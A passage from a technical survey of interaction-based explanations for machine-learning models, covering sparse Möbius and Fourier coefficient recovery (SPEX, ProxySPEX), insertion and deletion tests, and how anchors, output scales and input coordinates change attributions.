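Here $\delta$ is a correction to the exponent, and $\eta$ is the sum of the order-$k$ coefficients divided by the sum of their absolute values. If positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel, $\eta$ is close to zero and the bound is weak.

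Their test used 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering data set, and three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They chose ten words in each sentence as inputs, so computing all the coefficients for a sentence requires 1,024 model outputs. They counted a coefficient as large if it exceeded 5% of the largest one.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
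| Sentences where the average output never falls | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average number of large coefficients in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average number in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The measured counts are low, but the 5% threshold is a poor measure of how well the large coefficients reproduce the output, because about 970 coefficients each just below it could add up to almost 50 times the largest coefficient. Ren and colleagues reply that the small coefficients mostly shrink roughly exponentially when ranked by size.

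The proof is weaker evidence than the counts. The test used $M = 9$, which excludes only one of the 1,024 possible interactions. An OR of nine of the ten words then satisfies all three assumptions, since it has no tenth-order term and its average output is 0.9 with one word present and 1 with two or more. Yet 511 of its Möbius coefficients are $1$ or $-1$. The theorem still holds for this function because $\delta$ can be large, but it does not show that there are few interactions, so whether a network has few large coefficients has to be measured.

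Ren and colleagues list functions with many Möbius coefficients, including parity, high-order ORs, periodic functions and any output with random noise. They consider parity untypical of classification, and suggest treating a large OR, such as one where any of many blue patches indicates sky, as a single concept. Noise is harder to dismiss because the variance it adds to a coefficient doubles with each order, as it does for anchored terms in general. They recommend estimating and removing small noise first.

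The count also depends on the extraction method. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), also from Zhang's group, found fewer large interactions with its own method than with the original Harsanyi formula. The comparison allowed $2\cdot2^d$ interactions for $2^d$ outputs, so the outputs no longer determine the coefficients, and a method can return a sparser solution among many that fit equally well.

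Another way to test for sparsity is to ask how well a short expansion predicts the output on random masks. The usual measure is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_m(\hat g(m)-g(m))^2}{\sum_m(g(m)-\bar g)^2},$$

where $\hat g$ is the short expansion and $\bar g$ the average output. For an expansion made of exact Fourier coefficients that includes the constant, $R^2$ is the sum of the Sobol' indices of the terms kept.

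In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues measured this for three models small enough to evaluate on every mask. One diagnosed breast cancer from 20 measurements, one rated reviews of 17 to 19 words, and one answered multiple-choice questions about passages of 15 sentences. The number of masks ranged from 32,768 to 1,048,576. In each case, a few thousand coefficients brought $R^2$ close to 1.

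This result is mainly evidence that a low-order polynomial approximates the model well. The procedure took the lowest-order products first and fitted their coefficients by least squares, so these may differ from the model's Möbius coefficients. With 20 inputs, a few thousand products include everything up to order three and part of order four. A function can be close to a low-order polynomial on most masks and still have many nonzero Möbius coefficients, some of them of high order.

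### Finding the coefficients without trying every mask

A text of 1,000 words has about $10^{301}$ possible masks. If only $K$ coefficients are nonzero, it might be possible to find them with a number of model calls that depends mostly on $K$. *Learning to Understand* does this for Möbius coefficients with an idea from group testing. In 1943, Robert Dorfman pointed out that pooling soldiers' blood samples reduces the number of syphilis tests, because one negative result clears everyone in the pool.

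The algorithm assigns the words to a small number of groups, which may overlap, and masks whole groups at a time. A word remains only if none of its groups is masked. With $b$ groups there are $2^b$ outputs, and their Möbius transform has $2^b$ coefficients. Each corresponds to a set of groups and is the sum of the original coefficients whose words together belong to exactly those groups.

If only one nonzero coefficient contributes to such a sum, the algorithm can identify the words in that interaction. It repeats the calls with an extra batch of words masked in every call. If the sum becomes zero, the interaction includes at least one word from the batch. If the sum doesn't change, it includes none. Testing each word separately takes $d$ batches. If no interaction has more than $t$ words, testing several words per batch reduces the number of batches to about $t\log d$.

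When several coefficients fall into one sum, the algorithm uses other groupings to separate them. Once it finds a coefficient alone in a sum, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in the other groupings, which may leave another coefficient alone there. The total number of calls grows like $Kd$ in general and $Kt\log d$ for interactions of at most $t$ words. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 nonzero coefficients, exact recovery took on the order of 100,000 evaluations.

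The guarantees assume that the nonzero coefficients are at random locations, but in real texts the words of a strong pair tend to reappear in strong triples. Kang and colleagues also tested the method on real models, with inputs that included reviews of up to 38 words. For the same number of terms, it gave a higher $R^2$ than Shapley or Banzhaf values on the cancer and sentiment tasks. It gained little on the multiple-choice questions, probably because the answer was usually in a single sentence.

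Noise is the main practical obstacle. A network's many small interactions act like noise on the large ones, and the alternating sums amplify it. *SPEX*, which shares several authors with *Learning to Understand*, reports that the Möbius algorithm fails in practice for this reason.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) looks for large Fourier coefficients instead. Each coefficient is an average of outputs multiplied by +1 or −1, so noise in individual outputs tends to cancel. The groups also work differently, because switching a group masks its present words and restores its masked ones. A product of signs changes sign only if the group contains an odd number of the words in that product.

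SPEX collects the coefficients into sums as before, then flips further batches of words to identify the coefficient that dominates each sum. Flipping a batch shows whether it contains an odd or even number of the words in that coefficient's interaction. Small coefficients in the same sum can make some of these results wrong, so SPEX chooses the batches using a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. The code makes it possible to recover the interaction's words despite a few wrong results.

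Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They computed $R^2$ on 10,000 random masks per review and compared SPEX with the additive function given by the Banzhaf values:

| Words in review | Model calls | Coefficients found, on average | $R^2$, additive | $R^2$, SPEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16–31 | 21,504 | 209 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 64–127 | 27,648–31,488 | 118 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
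| 256–511 | 35,328–39,168 | 100 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 82 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The number of calls barely grows with the length of the review, but the recovered coefficients miss nearly a third of the variance for the longest reviews. SPEX recovers fewer coefficients as reviews get longer, but these runs sorted all the coefficients into 768 sums, so it could not have recovered many thousands of them. The drop therefore doesn't show that long reviews involve fewer interactions. For reviews of 14 or fewer words, trying every mask takes fewer calls than SPEX and gives exact coefficients.

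Results on question answering were more mixed. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles and the inputs are sentences, SPEX reached 0.87 for 8 to 15 sentences and 0.63 for 64 to 127, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for the additive function. For 16 to 31 sentences, SPEX scored 0.67, below the 0.72 of a least-squares fit that included every interaction up to order three. That fit becomes impractical for longer texts. Shapley values did much worse by this measure, with an average $R^2$ of $-17$ on the longest reviews. They divide up the difference between the outputs on the full and the fully masked text, and their definition does not require them to predict the output on half-masked texts.

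Uniformly random masks are an odd test for long texts because $R^2$ hardly depends on how the model behaves when only a few words are missing. For a text of 1,000 words, a mask keeps about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. An AND of ten words is active on only one mask in 1,024, so it contributes almost nothing to the variance, even if it determines the output for the full text.

Some of the interactions were nevertheless informative about the full text. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Another test changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling"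 and "lever", which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls by using a pattern in the large Fourier coefficients. If a group of inputs has a large coefficient, the groups formed by leaving out one input usually do too. Among the largest coefficients for a sample of reviews and captioned images, this held for more than 80% of these smaller groups on average.

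The conversion formulas may explain this pattern. An AND of three words has equal Fourier coefficients for all eight subsets of those words. A model with a few strong ANDs would therefore show this hierarchy, and so would one with a few ORs.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to the outputs. It then computes the trees' exact Fourier coefficients by combining the two branches at each split with the same half-sum and half-difference as the fast transform. About 200 of these coefficients predict the output about as well as the full set.

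The tests covered inputs with 60 to 512 words, sentences or image patches, and used between 2 and 8 times $d\log_2d$ calls. The maximum is about 16,000 calls for 256 words and 37,000 for 512. ProxySPEX was on average about 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive model, measured by $R^2$ on 1,000 random masks. On film reviews and captioned images, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on images, because fitting the trees also takes time.

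The shortcut fails when the hierarchy is missing. In a simulation with ten random interactions of order five and no lower-order terms, the trees did poorly. A decision tree chooses its first split by the effect of a single input, and no single input changes the average output of such a function.

The inputs of a mask function can also be parts of a model. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Butler and colleagues masked attention heads, components that pass information between words. They switched off random subsets of the 96 heads in three adjacent layers and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. Collecting 5,000 of these measurements took about two and a half hours. Using interactions to decide which heads to keep gave higher accuracy on the remaining 111 questions than using additive scores.

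Most of these experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 are far larger, so the coefficient counts may not hold for them.

Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) return to the AND expansion in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*. They point out that its products are too similar for standard sparse-recovery methods. For instance, the AND of ten inputs and the AND of those ten plus an eleventh differ on only one mask in 2,048, so random masks rarely distinguish them. Products of signs don't have this problem, since any two different ones disagree on half of all masks.

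Their algorithm chooses each mask in the light of earlier outputs. For $K$ nonzero coefficients of order at most $t$, it needs a number of calls proportional to

$$Kt\log(d/t),$$

which they show is close to the minimum. Because the calls depend on one another, they can't all run in parallel. A variant needs about $t$ times as many calls but only about $t^2\log(d/t)$ rounds, however many coefficients there are. Both algorithms are for functions with exactly $K$ nonzero coefficients, whereas a trained network usually has many small ones as well.

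## Insertion and deletion tests

Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion can rank the inputs to one prediction in different orders, and a black box has no known correct ranking to check them against. Insertion and deletion tests compare the rankings by changing the inputs in ranked order and recording the output. An insertion test starts at the anchor $c$ and switches the inputs one at a time to their values in $x$, starting with the highest-scoring input. A good ranking makes the output rise early, so the area under the output curve is large. A deletion test starts at $x$ and switches the inputs to their anchor values in the same order. A good ranking should make the output fall early, so a smaller area is better.

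### Origin in image classification

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two tests for image classifiers. They use only the probability that the model gives to its predicted class as pixels are removed or added, so they need no human judgement. Researchers had previously judged an explanation mostly by whether it highlighted the object a person had outlined. But a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and an explanation that correctly highlighted the road would then score lower.

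The two tests used different anchors. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set pixels to a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because the sharp outline of a region inserted on a plain canvas can be misleading. An oval patch, for example, may look like a balloon.

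They used the tests to evaluate their own method, RISE, which runs the model on thousands of randomly masked images and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. If each pixel were masked independently with probability one half, this average would be the Fourier constant plus the pixel's own Fourier coefficient, so RISE would rank pixels exactly as Banzhaf values do. In practice it uses coarse, smooth masks that hide neighbouring pixels together. On photographs from the ImageNet collection, with the classifier ResNet50, the average areas were:

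| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM, a gradient method | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

### The area in anchored terms

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2023) extends the tests to models that predict a quantity and derives a formula for the area under the curve in terms of the anchored decomposition.

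Number the inputs in the order in which the test switches them. After $j$ switches, the inputs in $v_j=\{1,\dots,j\}$ have their values from $x$ and the rest are at the anchor. The output is

$$y_j=f(x_{v_j}{:}c_{-v_j})=\sum_{u\subseteq v_j}f_u(x).$$

An interaction therefore enters the curve only when the test has switched its last member. If that member is at position $m(u)$, the term $f_u(x)$ is part of $y_j$ for $j=m(u),\dots,d$, which is $d-m(u)+1$ times. Adding up all the outputs gives

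$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}}=\sum_{j=0}^{d}y_j=\sum_{u}\bigl(d-m(u)+1\bigr)f_u(x),$$

with $m(\varnothing)=0$, so the constant counts $d+1$ times. Some implementations divide by the number of steps or give the endpoints half weight. Neither affects a comparison of rankings, because every order has the same endpoints.

In a deletion test, an interaction stops contributing to the curve as soon as the first of its variables moves to the anchor. If that variable is at position $\ell(u)$ in the order, the term contributes to $\ell(u)$ points on the curve. For a main effect, the numbers of points in the insertion and deletion tests add up to $d+1$, so an order that improves one area improves the other equally if there are no interactions. Interactions can make the two tests rank orders differently.

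### Area relative to a straight line

A class probability lies between 0 and 1, but a regression output has no fixed range, so the raw area means little by itself. Hama and colleagues subtract the area under the straight line from $f(c)$ to $f(x)$. On the same scale that area is $(d+1)\,(f(c)+f(x))/2$, which leaves

$$\sum_{u\neq\varnothing}\left(\frac{d+1}{2}-m(u)\right)f_u(x).$$

The constant drops out. Terms completed before the midpoint of the order have positive weight, and later ones have negative weight. With signed scores, inputs that lower the output come last, so a good insertion curve may rise above $f(x)$ before falling back to it. The deletion test subtracts the area under the curve from the area under the line, so a higher result is again better.

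How would a random order do? The $k$ members of a set $u$ divide the other $d-k$ inputs into $k+1$ gaps: before the first member, between successive members and after the last. In a random order all the gaps have the same expected size, so an average of $(d-k)/(k+1)$ inputs follow the last member. The term then counts $(d+1)/(k+1)$ times on average, and the expected area relative to the line is

$$-(d+1)\sum_{|u|\ge2}\frac{|u|-1}{2(|u|+1)}\,f_u(x).$$

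This expected value is zero without interactions. Positive interactions put the average curve below the line, because an interaction contributes only once all its variables have been switched, and negative ones put it above. In the running example $x_1+2x_2+4x_1x_2$, going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the expected value is $-2$. The better order switches $x_2$ first and produces the outputs 0, 2 and 7. Their sum is 9, while the line gives 10.5, so even the best ranking scores $-1.5$. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that a ranking is bad, and scores for different predictions are hard to compare without knowing what a random order would give. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods with a reporting checklist, defines a faithful curve by comparison with a random ordering.

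### When the Shapley order loses

Suppose that three inputs have main effects of 3, 2 and 1, and that the only interaction is between inputs 1 and 2, with value $A$. Take $f(c)=0$. The Shapley values are $3+A/2$, $2+A/2$ and $1$. With $A=-1.5$ they are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which gives the order (1,2,3). The formula gives this order an insertion area of

$$3\cdot3+2\cdot2+1\cdot1+2A=14+2A=11.$$

Moving input 2 to the end delays the negative interaction. The order (1,3,2) has area $3\cdot3+2\cdot1+1\cdot2+A=13+A=11.5$, which is the highest of all six:

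| Order | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area | Deletion area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,2,3), Shapley | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | 8.5 |
| (1,3,2) | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| (2,1,3) | 0, 2, 3.5, 4.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| (2,3,1) | 0, 2, 3, 4.5 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| (3,1,2) | 0, 1, 4, 4.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| (3,2,1) | 0, 1, 3, 4.5 | 8.5 | 11 |

Once input 1 is in place, input 2 adds only 0.5, while input 3 adds 1. The Shapley value of input 2 includes only half of the interaction, so it stays above input 3's. The Shapley order loses the insertion test whenever $A$ is between $-2$ and $-1$. It also loses when $A$ is below $-4$, because the Shapley values then put input 3 first.

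The Shapley order is the best of the six in the deletion test, but no single order is best in both tests. The Shapley order removes input 1 first, which also removes the negative interaction, so removing input 2 next lowers the output by its full main effect of 2.

The same conflict appears in trained models. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) tested decision trees on nine tabular data sets, three of them regression problems, with 200 predictions for each tree. They compared Banzhaf values, Shapley values and several variants that weight coalition sizes differently. The variant with the best insertion area often did not have the best deletion area. They also proved a limit on any method whose scores are linear in the model's outputs. Because the method compresses $2^d$ outputs into $d$ scores, with more than three inputs there are always two groups of inputs for which the scores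 don't reliably show which one better combines a high output when present with a low output when absent. This worst-case result doesn't show that Shapley rankings are usually poor. But in their tests, a nonlinear method that searched directly for a good ranking had much better insertion curves than the others and competitive deletion curves.

### When the Shapley order is optimal

Hama and colleagues also identified a class of models for which the Shapley order is the best one. These are increasing functions of additive models,

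$$f(x)=g\bigl(h_1(x_1)+\dots+h_d(x_d)\bigr),$$

where $g$ is increasing. Logistic regression is an example: $g$ turns a weighted sum into a probability. Let $\delta_j=h_j(x_j)-h_j(c_j)$ be the change that input $j$ makes to the sum. Switching the inputs from the largest $\delta_j$ to the smallest makes the sum as large as possible after every number of switches. Since $g$ is increasing, every point on the insertion curve is then as high as it can be. The same order makes every point on the deletion curve as low as possible.

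Shapley values give this order. If $\delta_i\ge\delta_k$, then adding $i$ to any coalition that contains neither input raises the output at least as much as adding $k$ would. The Shapley value averages over such comparisons with positive weights, so the value for $i$ is at least as high as the value for $k$. The same argument applies to Banzhaf values, occlusion and changing one input at a time from the anchor. On a logistic regression, all of these methods therefore get the same test score, apart from ties, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

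*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a more general condition. If the best set of $k$ inputs is always part of the best set of $k+1$, then one ranking is best at every size. The function $x_1+5x_2x_3$ violates this condition when each input goes from 0 to 1, because the best single input is $x_1$ but the best pair is $\{x_2,x_3\}$. Møller and colleagues consider the condition unrealistic for many real models, and point out that anyone who presents a single importance map implicitly assumes it.

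### House prices and particle collisions

Hama and colleagues applied their criterion to two regression problems. The first was predicting house prices in Bangalore. The second was predicting the invariant mass of a pair of electrons from measurements in CERN collision data, such as the electrons' energies, momenta and charges. They compared KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, LIME, DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a reference output back through a network's layers), the plain gradient, and the gradient multiplied by the input.

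KernelSHAP performed best overall on the two data sets, but it required far more computation than integrated gradients, which did nearly as well. One plausible reason for the small gap is that the two methods give identical scores for multilinear functions, and the test uses the scores only to rank the inputs.

Binary inputs were difficult to handle with integrated gradients. If an input records whether a house has a swimming pool, the path from the anchor to $x$ can include points where that input equals one half. No such house appears in the training data, but the model's gradients at those points still contribute to the score. Hama and colleagues therefore considered several ways of handling binary inputs.

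### Results from 2025 and 2026

KernelSHAP also beat integrated gradients in later experiments, and not always by a small margin. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) tested explanations of models that take a person's genetic variants as input. When the test replaced variants independently, KernelSHAP had a deletion area of 0.39, compared with 0.48 for integrated gradients. A version of integrated gradients that used only valid genotype values reached 0.43, so impossible intermediate values seem to account for about half of the gap here. The paper's method, which follows paths through genotypes observed in real people, tied with KernelSHAP.

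For images, Møller and colleagues trained a network to output rankings that maximize the insertion area directly. They tested it on four ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 photographs, and subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion |
| --- | --- |
| Trained ranking network | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.422 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 |
| Plain gradient | 0.294 |

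The trained network came first on three of the four classifiers but only fifth on VGG16, where RISE was best. Its advantage comes partly from its training, since it was the only method in the table trained for this kind of test. It also had to remove less of an image than RISE or integrated gradients to change the predicted class, but this is another removal test and may favour it for the same reason.

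How the tests handle the sign of the scores can matter as much as the choice of method. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) reports two versions of the tests on ResNet50, one ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores and the other using only positive scores. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.165 in the first version and 0.020 in the second. Integrated gradients scored 0.080 and 0.076, so the order of the two methods reversed.

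The choice between ranking inputs by signed score and by the size of the score also arises in regression. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather and climate model with about 4.8 million input values, ranks them by the size of their integrated gradients and plots the absolute change in the output. It adds two control curves, one for a random order and one for ranking by the size of the input itself. The second control is useful because large inputs often have large scores whatever the model has learned. Ranking by the size of the score can place inputs with scores of $5$ and $-5$ next to each other, so their effects may cancel on the curve, whereas ranking by signed score would put them at opposite ends.

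Published areas are also hard to compare because the measured quantity varies. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens at a time and records how often the language model's prediction flips. A higher deletion area is then better, the reverse of the original convention.

### Limits of the test

An insertion test with 20 inputs evaluates the model at 21 of the 1,048,576 hybrid points. Two models that agree at those 21 points get the same score, even if their interactions differ everywhere else. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a high insertion area as evidence that the retained pixels are enough to produce the prediction along the particular sequence of images tested.

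The test also uses only the order of the scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 get the same result as scores of 100, 2 and 1, so a good result doesn't support any claim about how much an input contributed. Sometimes even the order makes no difference. For example, baseline Shapley and integrated gradients divide $x_1^2x_2$ differently, but inserting the inputs in either order to go from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ produces the outputs 0, 0 and 1, so this insertion test can't show which division is better.

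The result also depends on the values that replace the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion areas for more than 15 explanation methods on ResNet50, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement values. This can happen even for a linear model. If deleted inputs become zero, the best order depends on each coefficient times its input, which is what integrated gradients and occlusion compute. If deletion adds random noise, only the coefficients matter, and plain gradients do best. Møller and colleagues found a stable ranking under three kinds of replacement, but they compared only three methods, whose scores were far apart.

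Insertion rankings were steadier in the experiments of Picard and colleagues, but this was because about 80% of the insertion area came from images very unlike the model's training data. The top-ranked methods were therefore mostly those that restored a recognisable image fastest. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because most of its score comes from images close to the original. The paper also found that spread-out importance maps score better on insertion and sharp ones on deletion.

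## How the anchor, hybrid points and output scale change an explanation

The choice of replacement values affects the explanations themselves, as well as how methods rank in a deletion test. Explaining a prediction with anchored terms requires choosing an anchor, an output scale and input coordinates, and relying on the model's outputs at the hybrid points. Each of these can change which inputs seem to matter, even though the model and the prediction stay the same.

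### An input at its anchor value gets no credit

When $x_j=c_j$, every anchored term that involves input $j$ is zero, so the input's main effect, Shapley value, full effect and integrated-gradients score are also zero.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a model's output is $f(x)=1-x_1$, so a dark pixel is evidence for the predicted class. A black pixel scores 1 against a white anchor, 0.5 against a grey one and 0 against a black one, even though the model's output for that pixel is the same each time.

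Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found this effect in photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They explained an image classifier using integrated gradients with a black anchor, and the explanation for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. An anchor of any other single colour would leave out pixels of that colour. They also describe a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an anchor of zero, the explanation would give no credit to a blood sugar of zero, although that level would be fatal.

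The zero score is correct as a comparison, since the input doesn't differ from the anchor. It misleads when the anchor is supposed to represent missing information but is itself a meaningful value. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus as an image. Some disorders appear as an absence of the normal pressure pattern, so a black anchor looks like such a disorder.

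### Which anchor suits which question

| Anchor | What the explanation compares | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero or black | The case with an all-zero input | Zero may be meaningful or impossible |
| Mean | The case with the average input | The average may not be a possible case |
| Blurred copy | The image with its own coarse outline | Smooth regions get little credit |
| Nearest contrasting case | The case with a similar one that has a different outcome | Someone has to find or generate that case |
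| Many points, averaged | The case with a population | Needs more computation and a choice of population |

Many programs use zero as the default anchor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the path from zero to $x$ can start outside the region covered by the training data, where training does not constrain the gradients. The mean is usually closer to the data, but it can still be unlike any real case. For example, the mean ImageNet photograph is a uniform grey image, and the average Titanic passenger is partly male and partly female.

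When the anchor is a blurred copy of the image, a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes and gets little credit. Sturmfels and colleagues also considered the image furthest from the original, with each pixel set to the further end of the brightness range. No pixel then matches its anchor value, but the anchor still contains a lot of information about the original image. When the anchor is random noise, a pixel can match the original by chance, which is one reason to average over many anchors.

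An input can still get no credit after the scores are averaged over many anchors. For a linear model, this averaging gives the same result as using the mean of those anchors, so an input at its average value gets no credit. That is reasonable if the question is what makes this case unusual.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends an anchor on the model's decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. The scores then add up to the difference between the prediction and the cutoff, and a positive score means the input contributes towards the predicted class. But a boundary usually contains many points, so this rule alone doesn't determine the anchor.

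*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows how much the choice of anchor can change the question an explanation answers, using forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model whose path traces two lobes. With the mean state at the centre as the anchor, the explanations treated the two lobes roughly alike. With an anchor at the far edge of the left lobe, they instead describe why a forecast differs from the forecast for that extreme state. An input can then seem important simply because its value is far from the anchor's.

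An anchor close to $x$ can give a very different explanation from a neutral one. Hama and colleagues describe an adversarial image that differs from $x$ in only a few pixels but is classified differently. Only those pixels matter when this image is the anchor, while many pixels may matter when the anchor is a blurred image. Both results are correct, because the first shows how easily the classification can change and the second shows which pixels produce it, starting from a blur.

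Geiger and colleagues used generated contrasting cases for medical images. Their anchor is a healthy version of the patient's own image, produced by a generative model. They ran integrated gradients on three data sets and measured the share of credit outside the region that annotators had marked as diseased:

| Anchor | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
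| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 training images, averaged scores | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Mean of healthy images | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| Generated healthy version | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The generated anchor did best on all three, although most of the credit still fell outside the marked regions. The measure also favours this anchor, because a good healthy version differs from the original mainly in the diseased region, and unchanged pixels get no credit.

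Overlap with the marked region also doesn't prove that the classifier used it. Geiger and colleagues took the explanations computed with the black anchor, deleted all credit outside the marked regions and ran a deletion test. If the classifier relied on those regions and the test worked, the edited explanations should have done well, but they didn't on any of the data sets. Either the classifier used other parts of the image or the replaced pixels disturbed it, and the experiment couldn't show which.

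A good anchor for images would remove information without producing an image unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues found that none of the common choices meets both conditions. Their classifier confidently assigned classes to images made entirely of replacement values. They proposed searching for a separate anchor for each model, an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This improved the trade-off, but explanations of two models no longer share a point of comparison because each model has its own anchor.

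### Probabilities, log-odds and decisions

A classifier's output can be a probability $p$ or its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two contain the same information, but they can have different interactions. Take a model in which each of two inputs adds 2 to the log-odds when it moves from its anchor value to its value in $x$. In log-odds the interaction is always zero. In probability it depends on where the model starts:

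| Log-odds at the anchor | Probability at the anchor | One input moved | Both moved | Interaction in probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |

Probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds, steepest at zero. Starting from −4, the first input moves the model to a steeper part of the curve, so the second has a larger effect. Starting from 0, the first input raises the probability most of the way to 1, so the second can add little. Someone who sees only the probabilities might conclude that the inputs reinforce each other in the first case and duplicate each other in the second. Shapley values do not show this difference, since both inputs score 0.24 in the first row and in the last.

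Changing the output scale from log-odds to probability can also create higher-order interactions. Suppose the log-odds start at −4, two inputs each raise them by 2, and a third raises them by 4. Moving the third input changes the interaction between the other two from +0.28 to −0.28 in probability, so the three-way interaction is −0.56. Hama and colleagues note that applying an increasing function to an additive model generally introduces such interactions.

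A yes-or-no decision is another output scale. Suppose the model above starts from −4, and a lender approves an application if the log-odds exceed −1. Approval then requires both inputs (an AND rule), and the interaction is +1. If the lender lowers the cutoff to −3 without changing the model, either input is enough (an OR rule), and the interaction is −1.

When the log-odds are additive, Shapley values rank the inputs in the same order in log-odds and in probability. For other models the order can reverse. Suppose that, with a third input at its anchor value, moving only $x_1$ gives log-odds of −6 and moving only $x_2$ gives −3. When the third input is moved as well, the log-odds are 1 with $x_1$ and −1 with $x_2$. Then $x_2$ has the higher Shapley value in log-odds, by 0.5, and $x_1$ has the higher one in probability, by 0.21, whatever the outputs at the remaining points. The difference between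 −6 and −3 is large in log-odds but only 0.045 in probability.

Log-odds suit someone studying how a model combines evidence, because they remove interactions that arise only because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1. Probabilities are better for a patient deciding whether a risk is worth treating. A rejected applicant may care most about the decision itself, but it is a step function, so small changes in the inputs often have no effect on it. The ANOVA terms also depend on the scale, since the average probability is generally not the probability at the average log-odds.

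### Mixing the inputs

Recoding a single input doesn't change the anchored terms, but mixing two inputs can change them completely. The product $x_1x_2$ is a pure interaction when the anchor is $(0,0)$, but it is also a difference of two squares:

$$x_1x_2=\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{4}-\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}.$$

When the inputs are the sum and the difference, the function has two main effects and no interaction, whatever the anchor. At $(2,10)$, the sum contributes 36 and the difference contributes −16. In the original inputs, the whole output of 20 comes from one interaction.

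The two explanations differ because they use different hybrid points. In the original inputs, these are $(2,0)$ and $(0,10)$. Moving the sum to 12 while the difference stays at 0 gives $(6,6)$, and moving the difference to −8 while the sum stays at 0 gives $(-4,4)$. If the model accepts only positive inputs, it has no output at $(-4,4)$, so the change of coordinates would remove the interaction but require an impossible hybrid point.

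Replacing the inputs with combinations of them sometimes has the opposite effect and makes the hybrids possible. Suppose a patient has a blood pressure of 95 over 60 and the anchor is 160 over 100. The hybrid with the patient's systolic pressure and the anchor's diastolic pressure is 95 over 100, which cannot occur. If the inputs are instead the diastolic pressure and the difference between the two pressures, the hybrids are 120 over 60 and 135 over 100. The scores then describe the difference instead of the systolic pressure, which a doctor may or may not prefer.

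An analyst can also search for coordinates that remove interactions, but the search gets harder as inputs are added. Ba and colleagues tested their search method on sets of matrices with a known sparse solution. Without noise and from random starting points, one version fully succeeded on all 100 sets for two inputs and on 71 of 100 for five. Using a coarse grid search to find better starting points raised the five-input result to 93.

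### A hybrid point in the Boston housing data

Mase and colleagues give an example in which one hybrid point seems to have determined which input ranked first. They fitted a tree-based model to data on 506 neighbourhoods around Boston, predicting median house value from 13 inputs. They then explained the prediction for one neighbourhood, using the average of all the rows as the anchor. The model predicted $28,380 for the neighbourhood and $13,430 for the anchor.

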